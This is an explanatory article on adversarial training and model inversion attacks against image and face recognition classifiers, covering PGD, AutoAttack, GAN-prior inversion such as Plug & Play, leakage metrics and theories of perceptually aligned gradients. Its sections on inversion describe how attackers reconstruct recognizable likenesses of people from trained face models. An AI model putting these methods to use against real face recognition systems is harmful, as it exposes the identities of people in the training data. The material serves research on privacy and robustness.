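# Adversarial robustness and vulnerability to model inversion

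## Adversarial training, model inversion and how leakage is scored

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "truck", "bird" or, in face recognition, a person's name. An attacker can fool it with an adversarial example, a picture changed so slightly that people often don't notice, but the classifier returns the wrong label. The best-established defense is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on the most damaging small changes they can find. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a trained classifier uses it to reconstruct recognizable features of its training pictures, such as the face of a person it can identify.

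Researchers long studied adversarial robustness and model inversion separately. But adversarial attacks and inversion attacks both rely on the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input, and adversarial training changes that gradient. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, concluded that adversarial training makes inversion easier. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that across many kinds of face recognition model, the more robust ones tend to leak more, and that standard measurements had understated the leakage. Whether a practical model can be private without giving up robustness remains open.

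### Scores, loss and the input gradient

A classifier with $C$ classes turns an image $x$ into $C$ numbers, the logits $o_1, \dots, o_C$. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. Softmax converts the logits into positive scores that add up to one, $p_j = e^{o_j} / \sum_k e^{o_k}$. People commonly read $p_j$ as the model's confidence in class $j$.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the network's score for the correct class $y$ given input $x$. The loss is near zero when this score is close to one and grows as the score falls. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes slightly, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

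The same calculation works with the roles exchanged. Hold the weights still, treat the pixels as the variables, and the result is the input gradient $\nabla_x L$: one number for every pixel and color channel, giving the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that value changes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out as

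$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x o_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x o_i .$$

The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits. As $p_y$ approaches one, every other probability approaches zero, and so do all the weights. A very confident classifier therefore has almost no usable cross-entropy gradient, which hinders both the construction of adversarial examples and model inversion.

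### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example for a correctly classified image $x$ is another valid image $x'$ that is at most a distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$ but that the model puts in a different class. To interpret $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation budget, readers need to know the norm, which defines distance, and the pixel scale. Most of the work discussed here uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A budget of 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.

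The simplest way to find such an image is to take one step in the direction that raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, which adds $\varepsilon$ to each pixel value whose gradient is positive and subtracts it where the gradient is negative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tried it on an ordinary network for reading handwritten digits. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%, with a fairly generous budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger because it takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

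$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to its limit.

Mądry and colleagues then built the attack into the definition of what training should achieve. Where ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss, adversarial training looks for weights that minimize the average of the worst loss within the budget:

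$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most, and the outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. No known method computes the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate it. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs a few PGD steps, replaces the images with the perturbed versions, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights as usual.

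This method could fail in two ways. First, PGD might stop at a poor local maximum and miss much worse perturbations nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence about attacks that use gradients, but it cannot exclude rare, isolated points with higher loss. Second, the weight update might not reduce the adversarial loss, because the theorem that justifies computing it at the worst-case image assumes a smoother function than these networks provide. In practice, the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

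Adversarial training made the network partly robust. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, cats and trucks, the adversarially trained network correctly labeled 87.3% of unaltered test images, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 out of 255. It was less accurate on unaltered images than a network of the same design with ordinary training, which labeled 95.2% correctly. Robustness also required large networks, since very small ones trained against PGD returned the same class for every image.

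### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a given budget. A better attack can only lower this figure, so any published value is an upper estimate of the true robustness, and a weak attack can make a fragile model appear robust.

This happened often enough that Croce and Hein built a standard test, AutoAttack, with no settings for the user to tune. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not fade when the model is very confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

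Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but another defense fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Used alone against that second defense, the cross-entropy version of PGD gave a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while the version with the other loss fooled the model on every image.

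AutoAttack has since become the common measure of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Studies of face recognition also use AutoAttack, but often with much smaller perturbation budgets. At a budget of 0.031, nearly every face model without adversarial training has a robust accuracy close to zero, which makes the models impossible to tell apart by this measure. Smith and colleagues therefore compare models at 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001.

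### Inversion by changing pixels

In a model inversion attack, the attacker picks a class $c$ and searches for an input that the target model assigns strongly to that class, hoping it will look like the class. Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart published the best-known early version for images in 2015. It adjusts an image's pixels directly, by gradient descent, until the score for the chosen person is high. Against simple models it produced blurry but identifiable faces. The demonstration used 400 grayscale photographs, and Mejia and colleagues note that even there the attack worked only for people whose pose hardly varied between pictures.

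Set beside PGD, the procedure looks familiar. A basic inversion step is

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x^t - \eta\,\nabla_x L(x^t, c)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and clipping keeps the pixels within the valid range. The maker of an adversarial example raises the loss for the true class, whereas the inversion attacker lowers the loss for a chosen class. Some adversarial attacks also aim at a chosen wrong label, and then even this difference disappears. What remains is the starting point and the limit on movement: an adversarial example begins at a real photograph and must stay within the budget, while inversion may begin at a blank image and go anywhere. Mejia and colleagues, who start from uniform gray and raise the logit of the chosen class, describe their own method as very similar to PGD for this reason.

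The resemblance explains why the direct method fails on deep networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran it against three face recognition networks. The networks assigned the images to the intended people, but the images were meaningless patterns, and a separate classifier did not recognize the right person in any of them. Zhang and colleagues call these images "adversarial examples". The term fits because an ordinary classifier responds to many faint patterns, called non-robust features, that predict the class well but are meaningless to people. A search with no other constraint finds those patterns long before it finds a face.

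### Inversion through an image prior

Zhang and colleagues' solution was to restrict the search to realistic pictures. They first trained a generative adversarial network on public photographs. Such a network has two parts: a generator $G$, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones and so pushes the generator toward realism. The public photographs need no labels and need not show anybody from the private data. They supply a general knowledge of faces, and the generator then serves as an image prior. The attacker no longer changes pixels but searches over $z$:

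$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; L(G(z), c) + \lambda\,L_{\text{prior}}(z),$$

where the last term penalizes unrealistic images and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

This search still follows the target model's input gradient. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) use the chain rule to write the gradient for $z$ as $J_G^\top \nabla_x L$, where the matrix $J_G$ records how the image changes as each entry of $z$ changes. Multiplying by $J_G^\top$ keeps the parts of the input gradient that correspond to changes the generator can produce, such as a wider jaw or darker hair, and discards the rest.

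The separate classifier recognized the right person in 28% to 46% of the reconstructions made with the prior, depending on the network, compared with 0% for direct pixel search. A control run that used the prior without the target model produced realistic faces but also scored 0%, so the identities must have come from the attacked networks.

The Plug & Play attack, introduced by Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) in *Plug & Play Attacks*, recurs in most recent studies. It uses a publicly available face generator, StyleGAN2, and can attack any number of target models without retraining the generator. As an inversion attack nears success, the score for the chosen class approaches one, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes before the details of the face are refined. Struppek and colleagues therefore replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, whose gradient persists at high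 scores. Against one face recognition network, going back to cross-entropy cut the success rate from 93.95% to 76.02%.

Even with a good prior, an attack can produce misleading results. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that the target model assigns to the same person with scores close to one, though none resembles that person. When they randomly cropped and resized the images, the scores fell almost to zero, as expected of a fragile, adversarial pattern. Their attack therefore keeps only reconstructions whose scores stay high after these changes. They note in a footnote that a robust target model might avoid giving misleading images high scores.

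### What the attacker can see

The inversion attacks described so far assume white-box access, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Struppek and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to leaks, hacks and dishonest cloud providers. They give the example of a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition, from which the thief might extract the model but no photographs. White-box tests also make sense for estimating the most a model could reveal.

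With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's scores or, in the most restricted case, only the label. In 2022, Struppek and colleagues still considered it an open question whether attacks like theirs could work without gradients. Attacks for these settings have since appeared, including those in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) and, for scores, *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024). But the comparisons between robust and standard models come mostly from white-box tests, where the input gradient is directly available.

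### A likeness, not a photograph

Modern inversion attacks usually try to recover the characteristics of a class rather than a particular training image, although the phrase "reconstructing training data" can suggest the latter. Struppek and colleagues define success in terms of the features that characterize a class, such as hair color, wrinkles or the distance between the eyes, and compare the attacker to a police sketch artist. The clothing and backgrounds in their reconstructions came from the generator, since the tightly cropped training photographs showed neither. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, similarly aim for varied, realistic samples that describe each class accurately.

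How much this matters depends on what a class is. An image of a typical bird reveals little about any one bird photograph, and Struppek and colleagues remark that their successful attacks on a classifier of dog breeds probably carry no privacy risk. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a good likeness of the class can identify that person even if it doesn't match any stored photograph. The likeness may still be incomplete, since a classifier only has to learn what distinguishes a person from the others in the data and may ignore the rest.

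The distinction also limits some privacy techniques, such as differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the finished model. Zhang and colleagues applied it to digit classifiers and found that their attack still recovered class information, even under strict privacy settings. They reason that hiding one image's contribution does not hide what all images of a class have in common.

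### Attack accuracy and embedding distance

Researchers score reconstructions with an evaluator, a separate classifier trained to recognize the same people, usually an Inception-v3 model. The target model is unsuitable because the attack has already pushed its scores close to one. Comparing pixels with a real photograph does little to help, since a face that is shifted or turned differs at almost every pixel but remains recognizable. AttAcc@1 is the share of reconstructions for which the evaluator's top prediction is the targeted person, and AttAcc@5 is the share for which that person is among its top five. Higher values mean more leakage. The evaluator must be accurate, and those in Struppek and colleagues' study labeled 96.2% and 93.3% of held-out photographs correctly on the two main datasets, but the scores still depend partly on the choice of evaluator.

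Those datasets are collections of celebrity photographs. FaceScrub contains 530 people. CelebA contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, but inversion studies normally use only the 1,000 people with the most images, about 30,000 images in total. A random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time on FaceScrub and 0.1% on CelebA. The Plug & Play attack on ResNet-152, a common network design, reached an AttAcc@1 of 92.73% on FaceScrub and 80.61% on CelebA with an image prior built from other people's faces. When Struppek and colleagues used a prior built from faces in artworks, the figures were 73.07% and 39.61%.

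The other common measure is a distance between images of faces. A network called FaceNet converts each face into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that pictures of the same person lie close together. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) uses the distance from the reconstruction to the nearest training image of the attacked person. Unlike with attack accuracy, lower values mean more leakage, because the reconstruction is a closer likeness. Struppek and colleagues give baselines computed on the datasets themselves, 0.63 for FaceScrub and 0.66 for CelebA. Against a smaller network trained on FaceScrub, their attack scored 0.74, while Zhang and colleagues' older method scored 1.26 under the same conditions. The corresponding AttAcc@1 values were 88.46% and 13.11%.

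That comparison used the same target network throughout and changed only the attack. A low leakage score may mean that the model reveals little or that the attack was poor, so Smith and colleagues treat measured leakage as a lower bound. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, also because the attack may be poor.

Comparing models is also difficult because accurate models tend to leak more. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for an attacker who knows the general distribution of the sensitive features. If one model gains more predictive power from those features than another does, the attacker can use it to infer more accurately what they look like for a given class. A model's leakage score can therefore fall just because the model has become a worse classifier. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat, which on its own would be expected to reduce leakage, so a fair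 test of its effect has to account for the lost accuracy.

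## The theory of why robust classifiers have recognizable gradients

Adversarial training changes what a classifier's input gradient looks like. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) displayed the loss gradient as a picture for networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and animal photographs from ImageNet. The pictures looked like static for standard models, but for robust models they traced edges and other parts of the object, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping extreme values. Input gradients in which a person can recognize meaningful parts of the object are usually called perceptually aligned gradients.

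Following such a gradient far enough produces a recognizable picture. Tsipras and colleagues trained a network on the animal photographs to resist changes of size 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of pixel values. They then used PGD to change images by a distance of up to 40. With the robust model, the altered image could often pass for an animal of another class, while with the standard model it looked like a noisy copy of the original. A basic inversion attack follows the gradient similarly, so an explanation of these gradients might also explain why robust models are easier to invert.

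### Robust and non-robust features

Most explanations begin with the kinds of pattern that a classifier can use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the pictured animal is. They scale it to have mean zero and variance one over the data. Suppose there are two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

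$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho,$$

which means that its sign tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is also robust if the agreement survives the worst change within the budget, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can reverse its average agreement with the label.

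These definitions do not mention people, but the choice of $\varepsilon$ links them to human vision, because researchers usually set it so low that people hardly notice the change. A pattern that people rely on has to survive changes they cannot see, so it will normally be robust. But a robust feature may mean nothing to a human viewer.

Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues tested how much a network can learn from non-robust features alone. For each training image, they picked a new class at random, added a small adversarial perturbation that made a standard model assign the image to that class, and relabeled the image to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabeled, with cats labeled as trucks, for instance. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared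 with 95.3% for a network trained on the normal data and 10% for random guessing.

In a harder version, all images of one class received the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong label for each class and do worse than chance on the real test set. Accuracy was still 43.7%, and on the animal photographs it was 64.4%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help classify real images.

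Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept only the features a robust model used. Ordinary training on it produced a network with substantial robust accuracy. When they built the set from a standard model's features instead, the new network had almost no robustness.

Later work disputes how much of the phenomenon this explains. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such cases as a separate kind, "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in a particular network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really features, because truly useful features should also be enough to learn good general-purpose representations. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*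 (2021), many non-robust features may be entangled with things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a standard model contains more recognizable information than its noisy gradient suggests.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival account, in which adversarial examples exploit interference between features. The interference arises because a network often packs in more features than its internal representation has dimensions to keep apart. The two accounts may be compatible. In an experiment on synthetic data, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) fixed beforehand which features were robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the non-robust ones, which left fewer to pack in. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features, and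 tends to increase it in networks with more capacity. Large robust networks may therefore do more than discard features.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier, a short calculation shows which features adversarial training removes. Such a classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and predicts the sign of the sum $w \cdot x$. Its loss $\ell$ depends on the margin $y\,w \cdot x$, which is positive when the prediction is correct, and the loss falls as the margin grows. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift every input value by up to $\varepsilon$. The most damaging shift is $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon |w_i|$ for each input value. The worst-case loss is therefore

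$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(y\,w \cdot (x + \delta)\big) = \ell\big(y\,w \cdot x - \varepsilon \|w\|_1\big), \qquad \|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i| .$$

PGD is unnecessary here because the formula gives the inner maximum exactly. Adversarial training of a linear model amounts to ordinary training with a penalty of $\varepsilon$ per unit of weight.

Let $\mu_i = \mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]$ be the mean signal of feature $i$, and suppose it is positive. A positive weight $w_i$ adds $w_i \mu_i$ to the average margin, and the attack subtracts $\varepsilon w_i$, for a net effect of $w_i(\mu_i - \varepsilon)$. If $\mu_i < \varepsilon$, any weight on the feature lowers the average margin under attack. The weight also makes the margin noisier, which raises the average of any convex loss, including the usual ones. So if the features vary independently within each class, the best weight for a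 feature with $\mu_i < \varepsilon$ is zero. With correlated features the threshold is only approximate, since a weak feature can still help by canceling some of the noise in a strong one.

Tsipras and colleagues, who derive the $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ term, tested the prediction on handwritten fives and sevens with a budget of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The standard classifier gave weight to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. The robust classifier's total weight $\|w\|_1$ was 13.69, compared with 41.08 for the standard classifier, and its accuracy under attack was 74.65%, compared with 14.95%. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the choice of features.

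### A worked example

This example uses a setup from Tsipras and colleagues, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Each input has a label $y$, either 1 or −1, and one visible feature that equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has 100 weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $0.3y$ and variance 1. A single weak feature is a poor predictor of the label. But the average of all 100 has mean $0.3y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is wrong only when noise pushes it more than three standard deviations toward the wrong label. A classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses the visible feature.

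An attacker with a budget of 0.6 can shift each weak feature by 0.6 against the label. Each weak feature's mean becomes $-0.3y$, the mean it would have for the other class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The visible feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.6 cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone keeps its 95% accuracy. Adversarial training produces that classifier because the visible feature's mean signal, $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, is above the budget, while each weak feature's mean signal, 0.3, is below it.

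An attacker can invert either classifier by starting from an input of all zeros and following the gradient toward class $+1$. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. Following the averaging classifier's gradient raises all 100 weak features by the same small amount and leaves the visible feature at zero. An increase of 0.3 in each weak feature is enough to make the input typical of the class, but a viewer would see nothing unusual because each value naturally varies by about 1. Following the robust classifier's gradient changes only the visible feature, so the attacker gets something a person would recognize.

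A real standard model would probably use both kinds of feature. The best possible classifier for this data gives the visible feature a weight of $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ and each weak feature a weight of 0.6.

| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.6$ | Visible feature's share of the squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
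| Best combination of all features | 99.9% | 0.2% | 19% |
| Visible feature only (robust) | 95% | 95% | 100% |

The best combination is nearly as fragile as the simple average, and its gradient is still mostly noise. But the gradient also contains the visible feature, which an attacker can find if they know where to look.

More data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness in this setup. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the visible feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$ once the attack budget reaches twice the mean of the weak features. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs therefore cannot exceed 19% under attack. The theorem depends on the assumed distribution, so it applies to photographs only by analogy.

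### Correlated features

Ilyas and colleagues study a model with correlated features. The two classes are Gaussian, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. The best standard classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$, so its gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. A difference between the classes along such a direction predicts the label well, but a small perturbation can reverse that difference.

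Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget leaves $\mu$ as it is and replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the bounds on $\lambda$ fall as the budget grows. The added multiple of $I$ means that the classifier no longer treats any direction as having very little variation. Suppose, for illustration, that $\mu = (1,\ 0.1)$ and that the variances are 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The standard gradient then points along $(1,\ 10)$, about 79 degrees away from the line between the class centers. With $\lambda = 1$, the robust gradient is only about 8 degrees away from that line. A step along it changes an example of one class into something close to a typical example of the other, which is what an inversion attacker wants. Ilyas and colleagues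 prove the general result only for the worst-case choice of $\mu$, so it does not guarantee an improvement in every instance.

### Robustness without adversarial training

These derivations concern training against worst-case perturbations, and the aligned gradients could be peculiar to that procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for them in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing. A smoothed classifier returns the average of a network's scores over many noisy copies of the input,

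$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x + u)\right],$$

and this averaging makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction. They trained the underlying network on images with random noise added, without an adversary.

Kaur and colleagues ran PGD toward chosen classes on a smoothed ResNet-50 for ImageNet, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image. The resulting images resembled the target class, as did those from an adversarially trained network, while the standard network again produced noise. PGD tended to produce one coherent object when there was more smoothing, and scattered parts of the object around the image when there was less. Even the better images often lacked overall structure, and one of a solar dish showed several overlapping dishes. Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye,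 and they present their results as support for the hypothesis that robust classifiers in general have this property.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose a geometric explanation that covers both training methods. Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel patterns, and the explanation assumes that they lie on a smooth surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold. A small change to an image $x$ can follow the surface and give another realistic image, for instance of a slightly turned head. It can also leave the surface and give speckle that no camera would record. Let the matrix $P_x$ keep only the part of a change that runs along the surface at $x$, and let $u$ be random noise. A model $f$ is off-manifold robust, to degree $\rho$, if

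$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x + (I - P_x)u) - f(x)\big)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(x + u) - f(x)\big)^2\right]} \le \rho .$$

Its gradient is aligned with the manifold, to the same degree, if

$$\frac{\|\nabla_x f - P_x \nabla_x f\|^2}{\|\nabla_x f\|^2} \le \rho .$$

Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent for normally distributed noise as its size approaches zero. For tiny $u$, the output changes by about $\nabla_x f \cdot u$, and the average square of this change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_x f\|^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the noise is restricted to directions off the surface, the average square is $\sigma^2 \|(I - P_x)\nabla_x f\|^2$. The $\sigma^2$ cancels in the ratio of these averages, so the first ratio becomes the second.

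The theorem is therefore close to a restatement. It concerns random noise instead of worst-case perturbations, and it compares two kinds of sensitivity without limiting either, so a model could satisfy the condition and still be easy to fool. It extends to larger noise only if the manifold is nearly flat. It also does not explain why robust training, which penalizes sensitivity equally in all directions, should reduce one kind of sensitivity more than the other.

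Srinivas and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that penalizing the squared length of the gradient during training first shrinks the part of the gradient that leaves the manifold. The training images contain no changes that leave the manifold, so shrinking this part doesn't raise the classification loss. Shrinking the part along the manifold eventually does, because the model has to respond to some changes along the manifold to tell classes apart.

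Ordinary training, by contrast, leaves the gradient largely undetermined. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can change a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites this result as a reason to use robust classifiers for image generation. The logit gradients can be changed this way because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit therefore adds $\nabla_x g$ to each logit's gradient but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

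A second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible with full knowledge of the data. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a distractor, such as a background that is equally likely for every class. They prove that the optimal classifier's gradients lie entirely on the manifold of signals. For a photo of a bird on a branch, the gradient would show the bird but not the branch. The proof assumes that each image's pixels can be divided this way, which fails when backgrounds also help to identify the class. It is a further hypothesis that people recognize exactly these gradients.

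The experiments support the argument, within limits. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust methods and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. As they gave the robust part of the training objective more weight, the networks became less sensitive to changes off the manifold, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed about the same. Beyond a certain weight, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

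Recognizability also peaked at a moderate level of robustness. Srinivas and colleagues compared each model's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to make noisy pictures more realistic. The similarity rose with robustness up to that level and then declined. If recognizable gradients make a model easy to invert, leakage should follow the same curve, and the most robust models may not leak the most.

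In the account of Ilyas and colleagues, non-robust features are real patterns in the data, and a classifier that stops using them loses accuracy. The geometric account instead treats off-manifold sensitivity as useless, so removing it does not reduce accuracy. The difference may be partly due to measurement, since an autoencoder that compresses images tends to discard faint patterns even when they predict the class.

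*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured how well the main directions of each network's perceptual manifold, roughly the set of inputs that it classifies as members of a class, overlap with those of natural images. The overlap was no better than chance for standard models. It rose with robustness, but was only slightly above chance even for the most robust models. Following a robust model's gradient from a given starting point may produce something recognizable, but the model still assigns a vast number of unrecognizable inputs to the class. That would explain why attackers may still need an image prior against robust models.

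### Training the gradients directly

If robustness produces aligned gradients, aligned gradients might also produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without adversarial training. They added a term to the usual loss that rewards a small angle between the classifier's gradient for each class and a chosen target direction $g(x, y_t)$:

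$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{y_t = 1}^{C} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f(x)_{y_t},\ g(x, y_t)\big)\Big).$$

The simplest target direction pointed from the image toward the average training image of class $y_t$. A more elaborate one was the difference between a diffusion model's direction for class $y_t$ and its direction for images in general. Training used no perturbed images.

On CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 labeled 93.61% of unaltered images correctly and none under AutoAttack. Training gradients toward class averages gave a robust accuracy of 47.25% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Using the diffusion model's directions gave 55.39%, not far below the 60.82% of a network adversarially trained for that budget. The same method reached 23.97% against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255, compared with 37.59% for a network trained against that attack. Accuracy on unaltered images fell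 to 78.56%, a larger drop than in either adversarially trained network. On a smaller dataset, where adversarial training works poorly because there are too few examples, aligned gradients gave better results on both measures.

Increasing $\lambda$ made the gradients look more like the target classes and the models more robust. This is stronger evidence of a link than finding both properties in the same models, because the researchers changed one and observed the other. AutoAttack includes a method that uses no gradients, so the result is unlikely to come from gradients that mislead the attacker. But Ganz and colleagues also judged alignment by eye, and the added term may affect the network in other ways. They did not test privacy, but Peng and colleagues later used a related form of training to study inversion.

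### Image synthesis with a robust classifier

Some of the clearest demonstrations come from research on image generation. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to create pictures. For a chosen class, they drew a blurry starting image at random and ran PGD to lower the classifier's loss for that class:

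$$x = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y).$$

The results were varied and fairly realistic pictures of the ImageNet classes, produced without a separate generator from a classifier that was only 45% accurate. A mediocre robust classifier can contain enough visual information to generate images of a thousand classes, so low accuracy does not guarantee protection against inversion.

An inversion attacker has a harder task than Santurkar and colleagues, who drew their starting images from a normal distribution fitted to the training images of the chosen class. Each image therefore had roughly the right colors and layout before they used the classifier to modify it. An attacker without the training data would have to start from something else, such as a uniform gray image.

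The scores also need careful interpretation. The Inception Score, a common measure, is higher for varied images that a standard Inception network classifies confidently. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, ahead of the 233.1 achieved by BigGAN, then a leading image generator. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated and real images statistically and is better when lower, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that the classifier's images are in effect adversarial examples, which often work on other networks too, so they can inflate the Inception network's confidence. Evaluators in inversion studies are usually Inception networks as well, and attack accuracy could be inflated in the same way.

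In another test, the researchers masked part of a photograph and used the classifier to fill the gap. The filled area often looked much like the original. When it did not, it still tended to look plausible, so a plausible result does not prove that the method recovered the original content.

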